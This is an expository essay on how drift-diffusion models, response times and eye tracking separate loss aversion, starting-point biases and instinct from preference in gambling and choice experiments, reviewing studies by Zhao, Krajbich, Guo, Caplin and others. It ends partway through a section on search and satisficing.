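Most people refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, although accepting would earn them 50 cents on average. Economists call this reluctance loss aversion. Ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, isn't a plausible explanation. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that anyone who refused this gamble for that reason would also refuse every coin toss that could cost them $100, however much they might win. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains the refusal by giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Many researchers have since treated a person's refusal rate as a measure of that weight.

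Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia (2020), in *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, consider two explanations for refusing a gamble besides overweighted losses. A person may dislike gambling whatever the amounts, or may lean towards refusing before reading them. Each of the three mechanisms corresponds to a different part of the drift-diffusion model.

### Three mechanisms in one model

For this choice, the running total of evidence ends at +*b* if the person accepts and at −*b* if she refuses. The drift depends on the gamble:

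*v* = *g* × gain − *h* × loss + *k*

Here *g* and *h* are the weights on each dollar won and lost, so *h*/*g* is the loss weight of prospect theory. The constant *k* is the same for every gamble and is negative for someone who dislikes gambling. Both a high loss weight and a negative *k* are valuation biases, because they act while the person evaluates the offer. A lean towards refusing is a starting-point bias, in which the total begins at some point *s* below zero, closer to the boundary for refusal.

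Ruth, Paul and Dana all have a boundary of 1, and each accepts the $11 gamble 40 percent of the time. Ruth weighs gains at 0.05 and losses at 0.075, so her drift is 0.55 − 0.75 = −0.2. Paul weighs both at 0.05 but has a fixed dislike that adds −0.25, so his drift is also −0.2. Dana is indifferent to the gamble, so her drift is zero, but she starts at −0.197. With zero drift, the chance of accepting is (*b* + *s*) / 2*b*, where *b* is the boundary and *s* is the starting point, which gives 40 percent.

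| | Drift | Start | Accepts | Mean time to refuse | Mean time to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, overweights losses | −0.2 | 0 | 40% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Paul, dislikes gambling | −0.2 | 0 | 40% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dana, leans towards refusing | 0 | −0.197 | 40% | 0.86 | 1.12 |

Ruth accepts as quickly as she refuses, even though her evidence tends to favor refusing, because each path of evidence that ends in acceptance has a mirror image that ends in refusal after exactly the same time. With a drift of *v*, the path to acceptance is exp(2*bv*) times as likely as its mirror image, which for Ruth is 0.67. This factor doesn't depend on how long the path lasts, so acceptances are rarer than refusals by the same proportion at every duration, and both take the same time on average.

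Dana's paths don't pair up in this way, because she starts 0.80 from refusal and 1.20 from acceptance. With zero drift, her mean times are

time to refuse = [(2*b*)² − (*b* − *s*)²] / 3

time to accept = [(2*b*)² − (*b* + *s*)²] / 3

and acceptances take longer by −4*bs*/3, or 0.26. A gap of this kind for one and the same gamble is the signature of a starting-point bias. Comparing averages across different gambles would be misleading. Ruth refuses terrible gambles almost at once and accepts mostly those she finds only moderately attractive, so her refusals would be faster overall even though she has no lean.

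The signature also depends on the drift staying the same each time the person sees the gamble. Suppose someone with a neutral start is pessimistic half the time, with a drift of −1, and indifferent the other half, with a drift of 0. Most of her refusals come from the pessimistic half, when she decides more quickly. She refuses in 0.85 units on average and accepts in 0.95, much as if she had started with a lean toward refusing. Zhao and colleagues assume that the drift does not vary in this way.

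### How far choices alone could go

Choices over many gambles can separate Ruth from the others. Her drift grows in proportion to the stakes, so she accepts 47 percent of even bets for $2 but only 27 percent of even bets for $20. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally but has a fixed dislike or a starting-point bias accepts small and large even bets equally often.

Telling a fixed dislike from a lean is much harder. The table shows the share of gambles a person would accept if a dislike lowered every drift by 0.2, and the share if a lean instead moved every starting point to −0.197.

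| Drift before either bias | With the fixed dislike | With the lean |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8% | 7% |
| −0.5 | 20% | 19% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 64% |
| 1 | 83% | 81% |

The two columns never differ by more than two percentage points, and with 200 choices about one gamble, chance shifts an acceptance rate by two or three points. Enough choices would separate the columns, because the log odds of accepting rise in a straight line with the drift under a fixed dislike but bend slightly under a lean. However, diminishing satisfaction from larger gains, or a slightly different noise distribution, could produce a similar bend. The difference in Dana's response times is easier to detect, since over 200 choices it is a little more than twice its standard error.

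### Two experiments on accepting and refusing

Zhao and colleagues registered their methods, models and main hypotheses in advance. In their first experiment, 49 people each accepted or refused 200 coin tosses with gains and losses between $1 and $10. Every combination of whole-dollar amounts appeared twice, with the gain and the loss on opposite sides of the screen. Participants began with $10, and one randomly chosen gamble counted for real money. The keys for accepting and refusing were swapped between blocks, so a preference for one key could not be mistaken for a bias towards refusing.

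People refused 71.5 percent of the gambles, and on average accepted only when the gain was more than 1.75 times the loss. Refusals took 1.30 seconds and acceptances 1.72. To check that refusals weren't faster just because the refused gambles were easier, the researchers adjusted each time for the amounts on offer and sorted each person's decisions into five groups by speed. Refusals became less common as decisions got slower.

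In the fitted model, losses had 1.5 times the weight of gains, the fixed dislike was close to zero, and the starting point was −0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. That starting point alone would make someone refuse 61 percent of the gambles she is otherwise indifferent to. Zhao and colleagues then removed one mechanism at a time and measured the loss of fit by the increase in the deviance information criterion, which penalizes models for extra complexity. The table includes their second experiment, in which one group saw mostly good gambles and the other mostly bad ones.

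| Mechanism removed | First experiment | Second, good gambles | Second, bad gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on losses | 364 | 1,071 | 186 |
| Fixed dislike | 188 | 363 | 129 |
| Starting-point bias | 957 | 769 | 914 |

The lean mattered most in two of the three columns. It also correlated at 0.88 with how often individuals accepted in the first experiment, while the loss weight was barely related to acceptance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers may have misread their findings. For example, a well-known brain-scanning study from 2007 used refusal rates as a measure of loss weight and related them to activity in a reward region.

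This conclusion goes a little too far. The criterion scores how well a model predicts choices and times together, which favors the lean because it is the only one of the three mechanisms that can produce fast refusals. Singhi, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2023), in *Using Computational Models to Understand the Role and Nature of Valuation Bias*, reanalyzed Zhao's first experiment and two others, and found a lean towards refusing and its signature in response times in all three. But when they tested only how well each model predicted which gambles people accept, removing the loss weight worsened the predictions most. In the largest dataset, with 94 people, the full model explained 92 percent of the variation in acceptance across gambles. Removing the lean left this at 92 percent, while removing the loss weight reduced it to 84 percent. They also estimated loss weights from choices alone, and in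 two of the three datasets these agreed most closely with the drift-diffusion model's loss weights, not with its lean. The lean therefore mainly helps predict how often a person refuses, rather than which gambles she refuses.

### Changing what people expect

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the lean arises because people start closer to whichever answer has usually been better, and they tested this in their second experiment. They gave 52 people gambles with gains of $6 to $15 and losses of $1 to $10, and 49 others gambles with gains of $1 to $10 and losses of $6 to $15. The first group refused 51 percent and the second 89 percent. The estimated starting point was −0.07 in the first group and −0.32 in the second, so expectations did affect it. But even people who saw mostly good gambles leaned slightly towards refusing. The fast refusals also appeared within the first 25 gambles, which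 suggests that people had some of this lean before the experiment began.

Both groups saw the 25 gambles with gains and losses between $6 and $10. These were the worst gambles the first group saw and the best the second group saw, so the first group disliked them more, accepting 13 percent compared with 35 percent in the second. But the first group was less prepared to refuse them. Its members took only 0.19 seconds longer to accept than to refuse, compared with 0.88 seconds in the second group.

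The estimates call for caution because starting-point and drift biases affect behavior in similar ways, so an error in estimating one tends to produce an opposite error in the other. *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* describes this as a suspected problem in its own results, in which the two biases also moved in opposite directions. Here, however, the raw acceptance rates and response times show the contrast without a model. The shared gambles also provide evidence against the idea that changing moods produce the fast refusals. Mood swings around a strongly negative average should create a larger gap than swings around a nearly neutral one, but the group with the more negative drift had the smaller gap.

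The manipulation also changed the loss weight, which averaged 2.11 among people who saw good gambles and 1.03 among those who saw bad ones. The second group instead showed a fixed dislike, estimated at −0.42. If a few hundred gambles can halve someone's loss weight, it is hard to regard that weight as a stable taste. The mechanisms may also reinforce each other. Someone who overweights losses refuses most offers, and if her starting point adapts to what she usually does, she will come to lean towards refusing. The loss weight would then be partly responsible for the lean, and the lean's close correlation with acceptance would exaggerate its importance as a cause.

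### Gaze, pupils and brain signals

If the lean towards refusing and the loss weight are separate processes, they might leave separate traces in the body. Feng Sheng, Michael Platt and their co-workers looked for these traces in a 2020 experiment in which, according to the University of Pennsylvania, 94 people wearing eye-tracking headsets each made two rounds of 100 gambling decisions. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, summarize the findings in a 2024 follow-up, *Decomposing loss aversion from a single neural signal*. A high loss weight was associated with looking more at losses, while a lean towards refusing was associated with pupils that widened more for acceptances than for refusals.

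Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort. Dana needs about one and a half times as much evidence to accept as to refuse, so accepting should take her more effort and widen her pupils more. Ruth's two boundaries are equally far away, so the model predicts no such difference in effort for her. Pupil measurements could therefore distinguish two people who refuse equally often. But accepting also puts money at risk, and the prospect of a coin toss might widen the pupils regardless of how much evidence came before it. The link between pupil response and the lean toward refusing therefore rests on their correlation across people, not on the larger response to acceptances alone.

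Gaze is also less closely related to loss weight than it first appears. In *The attention–aversion gap*, Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues found that people pay more attention to losses than to gains even when their choices show no loss aversion. Extra attention to losses may also cause what looks like a high loss weight. Singhi and colleagues simulated people who value gains and losses equally but attend to losses more often, and others who attend to both equally but overweight losses. A model of either group could fit the other group's choices and response times well.

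Wang and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 41 people making similar decisions. The participants accepted 27 percent of the gambles, taking 1.73 seconds to accept and 1.21 to refuse. Their average starting point, converted to the scale used here, was −0.198, almost the same as Dana's. Dropping either the lean or the loss weight worsened the model's fit. The P3 is a signal the brain produces about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person sees something relevant to a decision. It was larger before acceptances than before refusals, and the size of this difference predicted a person's lean but not their loss weight. At the front of the scalp, the P3 also responded about twice as strongly to an extra unit of loss as to an extra unit of gain, and an imbalance of this kind predicted the loss weight but not the lean. With 41 people, the evidence linking the imbalance to the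 loss weight is statistically weak. The model also had no term for a fixed dislike, so it could not test all three mechanisms.

In trading, the lean depends on what a person already owns. In *The art of the deal*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 64 people act as both buyers and sellers of lottery tickets. As buyers, they accepted 40 percent of the offers. Both roles involved the same tickets at the same prices, so consistent people would have sold about 60 percent of the time, but they sold only 47 percent. They started slightly closer to keeping their money as buyers (about −0.06 on the scale used here) and slightly closer to keeping the ticket as sellers (about +0.05). A general distaste for lotteries would have pushed both starting points toward keeping the money, so this looks like a preference for the status quo. People also weighed a ticket about a quarter more heavily when selling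 it. As in the gambling experiment, gaze reflected the difference in valuation, and pupil size reflected the reluctance to change.

### A study that found no difference in starting point

Clay, Clithero and colleagues (2017), in *Loss Aversion Reflects Information Accumulation, Not Bias*, reached the opposite conclusion from Zhao. They measured the loss aversion of 104 students with a separate set of about 40 lottery questions and divided them into three groups, with average loss weights of 0.98, 2.07 and 3.53. The students then accepted or refused 144 gambles on one, three or five cards, with each card worth plus or minus 10 points. One deck had 55 percent winning cards and the other had 45 percent, but nobody told the students these odds.

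The starting points were nearly identical across the groups, at 0.47, 0.48 and 0.47 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. The drift towards accepting was only 0.28 in the most loss-averse group, compared with about 0.5 in the others. Clay and colleagues conclude that loss-averse people process information about gambles differently but do not start with a stronger bias against them.

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a lean contributes to refusals, while Clay and colleagues asked whether people who score high on loss aversion in one task have a stronger lean in another. If the starting point adapts to the offers at hand, as Zhao's second experiment suggests, a lean in the card game needn't match answers to a questionnaire. The students also showed little reluctance for a lean to explain, since they accepted 63 percent of the card gambles and did so slightly faster than they refused. The test was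 also not very sensitive, because the starting points had standard deviations of about 0.12, while the entire lean in Zhao's first experiment was 0.11 on the same scale. Clay's study does show that a lean isn't the full explanation, since the loss-averse group had a lower drift and the lean has no effect on drift.

Even with better data, measuring these quantities for one person is hard. In *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee applied four common methods to ten datasets, including data from Zhao's experiments, with 686 people and more than 140,000 choices in total. The methods gave similar typical loss weights for each dataset as a whole. For individuals, however, estimates from drift-diffusion and prospect-theory models had a rank correlation of only 0.4, and about 30 percent of people counted as loss-averse under some methods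 but not others. Some disagreement is expected because the prospect-theory models had no term for a lean or a fixed dislike, so the loss weight had to account for every refusal. These results are a reason not to tailor financial advice to one person's estimated loss weight, especially if the estimate comes from choices alone.

### What each mechanism implies for welfare

Suppose an adviser could accept the $11 gamble on behalf of Ruth, Paul or Dana. If losing $10 would hurt Ruth as much as winning $15 would please her, refusing is right for her, and the adviser should refuse too. Her loss weight then describes how the outcomes would affect her, and a dollar lost need not matter as much as a dollar gained. But the weight might instead come from a bad forecast. If she expects the loss to bother her for a week and it would bother her for only an hour, she has misunderstood the consequences.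 On Bernheim's definition, her refusal is then a mistake if she would accept the gamble once she knew this.

Paul might find suspense unpleasant or object to gambling on principle. The amounts would then leave out something he cares about, and an adviser who corrected for his fixed dislike would override a preference. If he refuses because he assumes the coin is rigged, the adviser should show him the coin. His dislike could also be left over from a run of bad offers, as it seems to have been for the people in Zhao's second experiment. In that case, it is weak evidence about what he would want next month. The drift-diffusion model assigns the same negative *k* in all these cases, so the adviser can tell them apart only by asking him.

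Dana's lean contains no information about this gamble, because she had it before she read the amounts. It can still be sensible. The drift-diffusion model is also the fastest way to decide between two possibilities at a given level of accuracy, provided the starting point reflects what the person expects. Suppose good gambles produce a drift of *v*, bad ones a drift of −*v*, and a share *q* of gambles are good. The best starting point is then

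*s* = log[*q* / (1 − *q*)] / 2*v*

If 40 percent of gambles are good and *v* is 1, this gives −0.20, almost exactly Dana's starting point. Someone who gets mostly bad offers saves time by being ready to refuse.

Her lean toward refusing hurts her when offers improve and she doesn't adjust. With a drift of 1, she would accept a good gamble 88 percent of the time from a neutral start but only 81 percent of the time from her own starting point. If she instead weighed gains and losses equally, at 0.05 each, the $11 gamble would give her a slightly positive drift, but a start of −0.245 would still bring her acceptance down to 40 percent. The adviser should then accept for her, even though she and Ruth refuse equally often. It is less clear whether her refusal counts as a mistake, even though it leaves her slightly worse off. Bernheim requires a misunderstanding, and there may not be one, since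 she has read the amounts correctly and knows what they mean.

Changing the question may help to identify people like Dana. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which loss aversion faded when people chose between a gamble and a sure $0 instead of accepting or refusing the gamble. The options are the same, so the wording is a frame. They attribute the change to the starting point, since neither the gamble nor the sure $0 is an obvious status quo, and they mention preliminary support from data they had not yet published. If Dana refuses the gamble less often when the alternative is described as a sure $0, an adviser has some reason to attribute her earlier refusals to her lean toward refusing. But neither wording misleads her about the gamble, so on Bernheim's approach the adviser has no grounds for discarding either set of choices.

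## Whether a fast choice is an instinctive one

In the drift-diffusion model, a quick refusal can come from a strong dislike of the gamble or from a lean towards refusing. An older way of using response times, which doesn't rely on the model, treats quick choices as instinctive and slow ones as considered. Analysts who accept it give quick choices less weight as evidence of what people want. The idea comes from dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Daniel Kahneman popularized these as System 1 and System 2.

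### Reading instinct from speed

In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, Ariel Rubinstein (2007) recorded how long several thousand students and members of lecture audiences took to answer questions on a teaching website. He classified their answers as instinctive, cognitive or "reasonless", and expected the cognitive answers to take longest.

For some questions, response times distinguish instinctive answers from calculated ones well. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to assume an average of 50 and answer 33 would answer two-thirds of 33, which is 22. People who answered 22 took a median of 157 seconds, while those who answered 20, 21, 23, 24 or 25 took a median of 80. The people who answered 22 probably took longer because they calculated it.

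For other questions, Rubinstein used response times to decide which answer was instinctive. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split $100, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Rubinstein couldn't tell in advance whether an equal split or a greedy offer was the instinctive one. People who offered less than $50 took about 25 percent longer than those who offered an equal split, so he concluded that splitting equally was instinctive for many people.

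Two questions about gambles show how loosely this method classifies choices. People who chose $3,000 for sure took a median of 20 seconds, compared with 32 for those who chose an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and Rubinstein called the sure prize instinctive. When the chances were 25 percent for $3,000 and 20 percent for $4,000, the smaller prize was again the quicker choice, at 36 seconds compared with 50, but he suggested that many people had chosen it without any reasoning. An analyst needs to know which label is right, because an instinctive choice may reflect a preference and a random one doesn't. Rubinstein acknowledged that he had classified answers intuitively and offered the distinction only as a suggestive explanation. He kept the distinction in a later study, *Response time and decision making*, which adopts Kahneman's terms.

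Other researchers used decision speed to infer which behaviour is instinctive. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people who decided faster gave more to a common fund, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness is calculated. Cappelen and colleagues also used response times to argue, in 2015, that fairness is intuitive.

### How the options determine which answer is fast

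Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that not every fast choice is intuitive, although intuition may well be fast. Speed also depends on how much the options differ in value, so the experimenter's choice of options affects how fast people choose.

In an invented example, a woman with a boundary of 1 and no lean answers two questions equally often. In one, the generous option is much better by her own standards, with a drift of 2 towards it. In the other, the selfish option is slightly better, with a drift of 0.5 towards it. Her generous choices take 0.58 units on average and her selfish ones 0.91, so generosity looks intuitive. If the selfish option is instead much better in one question and the generous option slightly better in the other, the two averages swap and selfishness looks intuitive,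 even though she still has the same boundary and no lean.

Krajbich and colleagues found this pattern in a game in which 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.82 seconds and generous ones 3.10, but people chose selfishly 64 percent of the time. The gap was larger for people who chose selfishly more often, with a correlation of 0.6, and close to zero for people who chose each option about half the time. When the researchers estimated how much each person valued money going to the other person and compared choices with equal differences in value, the gap was no longer statistically detectable.

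Krajbich and colleagues also showed how an experimenter could create such a gap by accident. In an existing experiment, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. They took the immediate payment 53 percent of the time, and the two kinds of choice took about equally long. The researchers then kept only the 140 of the 216 questions in which the immediate payment was fairly attractive. In this subset, people took the $25 in 68 percent of cases, and did so about a tenth of a second faster than they chose to wait. Someone who saw only the data from these questions could have concluded that impatience is instinctive.

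In the most direct test, Krajbich and colleagues repeated Rand's experiment with 175 people. Each member of a group of four received 40 units and could keep them or contribute to a common fund. In the original version, each unit contributed paid 0.5 units to every member, including the contributor. They added a version in which contributing cost more and one in which it cost less.

| Paid to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half of people |
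|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (original) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

People who chose faster gave less when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference in the original version could be due to chance, but it was in the opposite direction to Rand's result. Krajbich and colleagues attribute the reversal to the average contribution, which was slightly above half in Rand's data and slightly below half in theirs.

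The reversal is strong evidence against a fixed instinct to cooperate that makes cooperative choices faster. The evidence from equal differences in value is weaker, because the researchers estimated each person's values from the same choices whose times they were comparing. An instinct to be generous would therefore partly appear in those estimates as a taste for generosity. Strength of preference also doesn't explain all of Rubinstein's data. In his question with low chances of winning, 62 percent chose the $4,000 gamble, yet they took longer than the minority. If speed depended only on strength of preference, the popular choice should usually have been faster, so some of these people were probably calculating.

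Later work on generosity mostly supports the critique. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, cites a study by Merkel and Lohse that found no evidence for intuitive fairness after controlling for how difficult people found each choice. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) reports that the link between speed and generosity depends on how readily people take others' perspectives. One interpretation in the paper is that generosity is intuitive for people who already have others' outcomes in mind. But such people may also care more about those outcomes, which would make their generous choices faster without making them more intuitive.

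### The reply from dual-process theorists

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in a commentary on *Rethinking fast and slow*, agree that it is a mistake to call an answer intuitive just because it was quick. Dual-process theorists already called this error the labeling fallacy. But Pennycook and colleagues argue that the paper's critique applies only to theories that assign each answer to one kind of thinking. In other theories, people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict between two initial answers, and response times can test this.

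In one problem, a description of Paul makes him sound like a doctor, but he comes from a group in which 99.5 percent are nurses. Most people go with the description. In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic, people who did this took about five seconds longer when the percentages conflicted with the description than when both pointed to the same answer. People who went with the percentages also took longer when there was a conflict. This comparison doesn't require the researcher to decide which answer is intuitive.

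Pennycook and colleagues accept that the drift-diffusion model also predicts slower answers when the evidence conflicts, but they think another result is harder for it to explain. When the percentages were less extreme, with 700 lawyers and 300 engineers instead of 995 and 5, people took less extra time to give the stereotypical answer but just as long to give the answer that the percentages favored. The researchers' explanation is that people who go with the percentages spend the extra time overriding the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions. They also propose that some people who give the stereotypical answer never notice the conflict, and that this is more likely when the percentages are moderate.

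This is a reasonable defense of using response times to test theories of reasoning, but it gives little support to an analyst who wants to discount quick choices. The evidence comes from changing the problem, and an analyst usually has only the choice and its response time. Even when a question has a correct answer, quick answers aren't reliably worse. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy among 391 people taking a three-question test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) reviewed evidence on logic, generosity and moral judgment and found no solid ground for assuming that any of the answers usually called "deliberate" require slow thinking.

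### Framing effects under a deadline

Researchers can impose a deadline instead of comparing people who happen to be fast or slow. If instinct causes a choice distortion and deliberation corrects it, a deadline should make the distortion larger.

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) tested this with gambles in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2017. A participant might receive $78 and then choose between a sure $20 and a 26 percent chance of keeping everything. The sure option read "Keep $20" in the gain frame and the equivalent "Lose $58" in the loss frame. People typically gamble more in the loss frame, and this difference measures the framing effect. In the first experiment, participants had either one second to choose or as long as they liked.

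Two other teams repeated the task while tracking participants' eye movements: *Time to Pay Attention?* (Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson, 2021) and *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how often people gambled with ample time and with a deadline of about a second. Ample time meant no limit, except in Guo's third experiment, where it meant three seconds.

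| Experiment | People | Gambles, gain frame | Gambles, loss frame | Framing effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, first | 195 | 40% → 31% | 59% → 65% | 19 → 34 |
| Guo, second | 13 | 54% → 49% | 66% → 68% | 13 → 18 |
| Guo, third | 52 | 58% → 51% | 62% → 65% | 4 → 14 |
| Roberts | 45 | 52% → 34% | 64% → 64% | 12 → 30 |
| Gong, first | 26 | 36% → 11% | 49% → 85% | 13 → 74 |

The deadline increased the framing effect in all three experiments. Careless clicking can't explain this in Guo's first experiment, because random choices would have moved the choice percentages in both frames towards 50. But the instructions in that experiment also differed, with "Respond quickly" under the deadline and, for most participants, "Maximize your money" without it. Guo and colleagues gave participants the same goals with and without the deadline in the other two experiments, and the effect still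 grew. They take this as support for a fast, emotional system that reacts to words such as "lose".

Roberts and colleagues attribute the deadline's effect on choices to what people had time to look at. Under the deadline, participants looked directly at only one option before choosing in 54 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent when they had unlimited time. When they looked at only one option, they nearly always chose it. Where they looked first depended on the frame, because the charts used different shades for gains and losses, which people could see in their peripheral vision. In the gain frame, the deadline reduced the share of trials in which they looked at the gamble first from 42 to 32 percent. In the loss frame, the deadline changed neither first looks nor choices.

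Gong's first experiment fits this account less well. The deadline again shifted first looks only in the gain frame, but choices changed greatly in both frames. First looks therefore can't explain the increase in gambling in the loss frame. The size of that increase is uncertain, because the paper reports an average of 49 percent without a deadline but 69 and 57 percent for the same trials split by screen position.

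Their second experiment, with 24 people, gives the attention account better support. One option appeared half a second before the other, and under the deadline people gambled more when the gamble came first. The researchers set the order, so this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between gaze and choice, which could arise because people look first at what they already want. The deadline no longer increased the framing effect overall, only in combination with the order of the options.

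A third explanation is that people rely more on a default answer under time pressure, which requires neither emotion nor missed information. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* reports this pattern, with the safe option as the default for gains and the risky one for losses. Suppose someone is indifferent between the options based on the amounts alone, but the frame moves her starting point 0.2 towards the safe option. With a boundary of 1, she chooses the safe option 60 percent of the time. If she lowers her boundary to 0.5 to meet a deadline, she chooses it 70 percent of the time.

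### Why the explanation changes the correction

If emotion drives the hurried choices, an analyst should give people more time and discount what they chose under pressure. If people instead missed information because they were hurried, the analyst should discount any choice made without looking at both options, even a slow one, and keep quick choices made after a glance at each. In that case, more time would help only if people used it to look at both options.

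Bernheim's definition of a mistake fits someone who takes the $20 without seeing the gamble better than someone who sees both options and dislikes the word "lose". The first person has misunderstood what was on offer, and her choice is a mistake if she would gamble after seeing both. The second may have misunderstood nothing. An experimenter could separate the two cases by letting people study both options before the word "keep" or "lose" appears and the clock starts. If the deadline still increased the framing effect, missed information could not be the main cause of the increase.

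Neither correction removes the framing effect that remains without a deadline, which was 19 points in Guo's first experiment and 12 in Roberts's. A deadline can also reduce the framing effect, as Svenson and Benson found in 1993 with a limit of 40 seconds, which is long enough for quite different ways of deciding. Roberts and colleagues suggest that written problems and charts may also direct attention differently. They add that deliberate thought might lead hurried people to look at less, in which case the larger framing effect would come from System 2.

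### How well the drift-diffusion model predicts times in risky choice

If strength of preference, rather than instinct, explains how fast people choose, the drift-diffusion model should predict response times well. Hellmann and Pachur (2026) tested this in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, using 14 datasets with 1,388 participants and 199,157 choices. They used prospect theory to calculate the drift for each choice.

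Stronger preferences went with faster decisions much more clearly in some datasets than in others. The model fit well when people chose between two lotteries that each had more than one nonzero prize. It fit rather poorly when the lotteries were simple or when people accepted or refused a single gamble, as they did in Zhao's experiments on loss aversion. This weakens conclusions that depend on the fitted model, but it doesn't overturn the raw difference in response times that Zhao found.

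The preference estimates held up better than the predicted times. Hellmann and Pachur compared them with estimates from prospect theory alone, which ignores times, and found agreement of 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Predicting the times poorly therefore need not spoil the estimates. But this agreement also means that the times changed the estimates only modestly, and two models that share prospect theory can agree and both be wrong. Hellmann and Pachur conclude that a full account of response times must also include how people gather information.

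### One process or two

Recent studies have examined whether intuitive and deliberate decisions need separate models. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, told 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately when inferring the right answer from uncertain clues. The instructions substantially changed how long people took and how conscious the decision felt. Yet the same model, in which clues and options strengthen or weaken one another, could account for both kinds of decision. So a large difference in how long decisions take, even when they also feel different, need not mean that the process is different.

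Choices, as well as response times, could provide evidence for two processes. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes a model in which System 1 responds to an option's attractiveness and System 2 to its utility, and the two can disagree. Even this simple model predicts patterns of choice that existing models don't. For someone trying to infer preferences, the number of processes matters less than whether attractiveness and utility differ. A single process can also produce distorted choices if it starts out biased toward one option or uses only part of the information.

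### What a response time allows an analyst to conclude

A response time is most informative when it is too short for the task, as when a worker leaves the pension form before anyone could have read it. The inference that the worker did not read it depends on the number of seconds, whereas claims that fairness is intuitive usually rest on one group being faster than another. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reports Myrseth and Wollbrant's argument that the faster group may still have had time to deliberate. For example, the people who split equally in Rubinstein's data took a median of 43 seconds.

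A longer response time can show that a decision was close if the analyst compares it with the same person's other decisions and the questions take equally long to read and answer. To show that people lean towards one answer, the analyst has to compare response times for opposite choices at the same strength of preference, estimated from a separate set of choices, and use questions that favor each answer about equally often. Any remaining difference in response times could still come from a starting-point bias or from values that vary between occasions, so it wouldn't establish a separate instinctive system. If the study imposes a deadline, the analyst also needs to know that hurried and unhurried people saw the same information.

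Without these controls, discarding quick choices may remove some of the best evidence about preferences, since slow choices were less stable than quick ones in Konovalov and Krajbich's data.

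## What eye movements and information search add

A worker who spends four minutes on the enrollment page has probably read something, but the time doesn't show what. If she read only about plan D, staying in D is no evidence that she prefers it to E. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) makes the general point that when people stop looking before they have seen everything, choosing one option over another may reflect a preference, or it may mean that they never noticed the other. Records of what people looked at, clicked on or provisionally selected can help tell the two apart.

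### Recording choices before they are final

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin gave students lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written out as a sum, such as "seven plus three minus two". Every sum in a list had either three or seven operations. Since everybody prefers more money, the researchers knew which option was best. In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38 percent of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17 percent of the most they could have earned.

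These final choices show that students made mistakes, but not why. A student may have miscalculated the best sum or never reached it. The researchers therefore ran another version with 76 students, who could select any option at any time during two minutes and change their selection as often as they liked. The computer then picked a moment at random, and only the option selected at that moment counted for payment. This gave students a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option.

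Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, describe two models that such data can test. In alternative-based search, a person examines options one at a time and always holds the best one so far. If *S*(*t*) is the set of options she has examined by time *t*, and *u*(*x*) is the value of option *x* to her, then

selection at time *t* = the option *x* in *S*(*t*) with the highest *u*(*x*),

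and *S*(*t*) can only grow. This model doesn't specify when she stops. Reservation-based search adds that she stops as soon as she finds an option worth at least some fixed reservation level, and examines the whole list if there isn't one. This is Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, from 1955.

Final choices alone can't test either model. Whatever a person picks, an analyst can explain the choice by assuming that the person's reservation level is zero and that she looked at that option first. Assuming that she always searches in the same order doesn't help, because satisficing then makes the same predictions as maximizing utility, according to lecture slides from Columbia University. Suppose a worker reads about plans D, E and F in that order and would accept any of them. She takes D whenever it is on offer, and E when the choice is between E and F. She appears to prefer D to E and E to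 F, but her choices reflect only the order in which she reads about the plans.

Switches are more informative. If the worker ticks D, then ticks E and stays with it, she knew about both plans, so under alternative-based search she prefers E to D. We can't infer anything about F from her record. Under reservation-based search, some final choices are informative too. If she has ever held D and kept looking until she found something better, D must be below her reservation level. If she later ends up with D from another list, she must have examined the whole list and found nothing she liked more.

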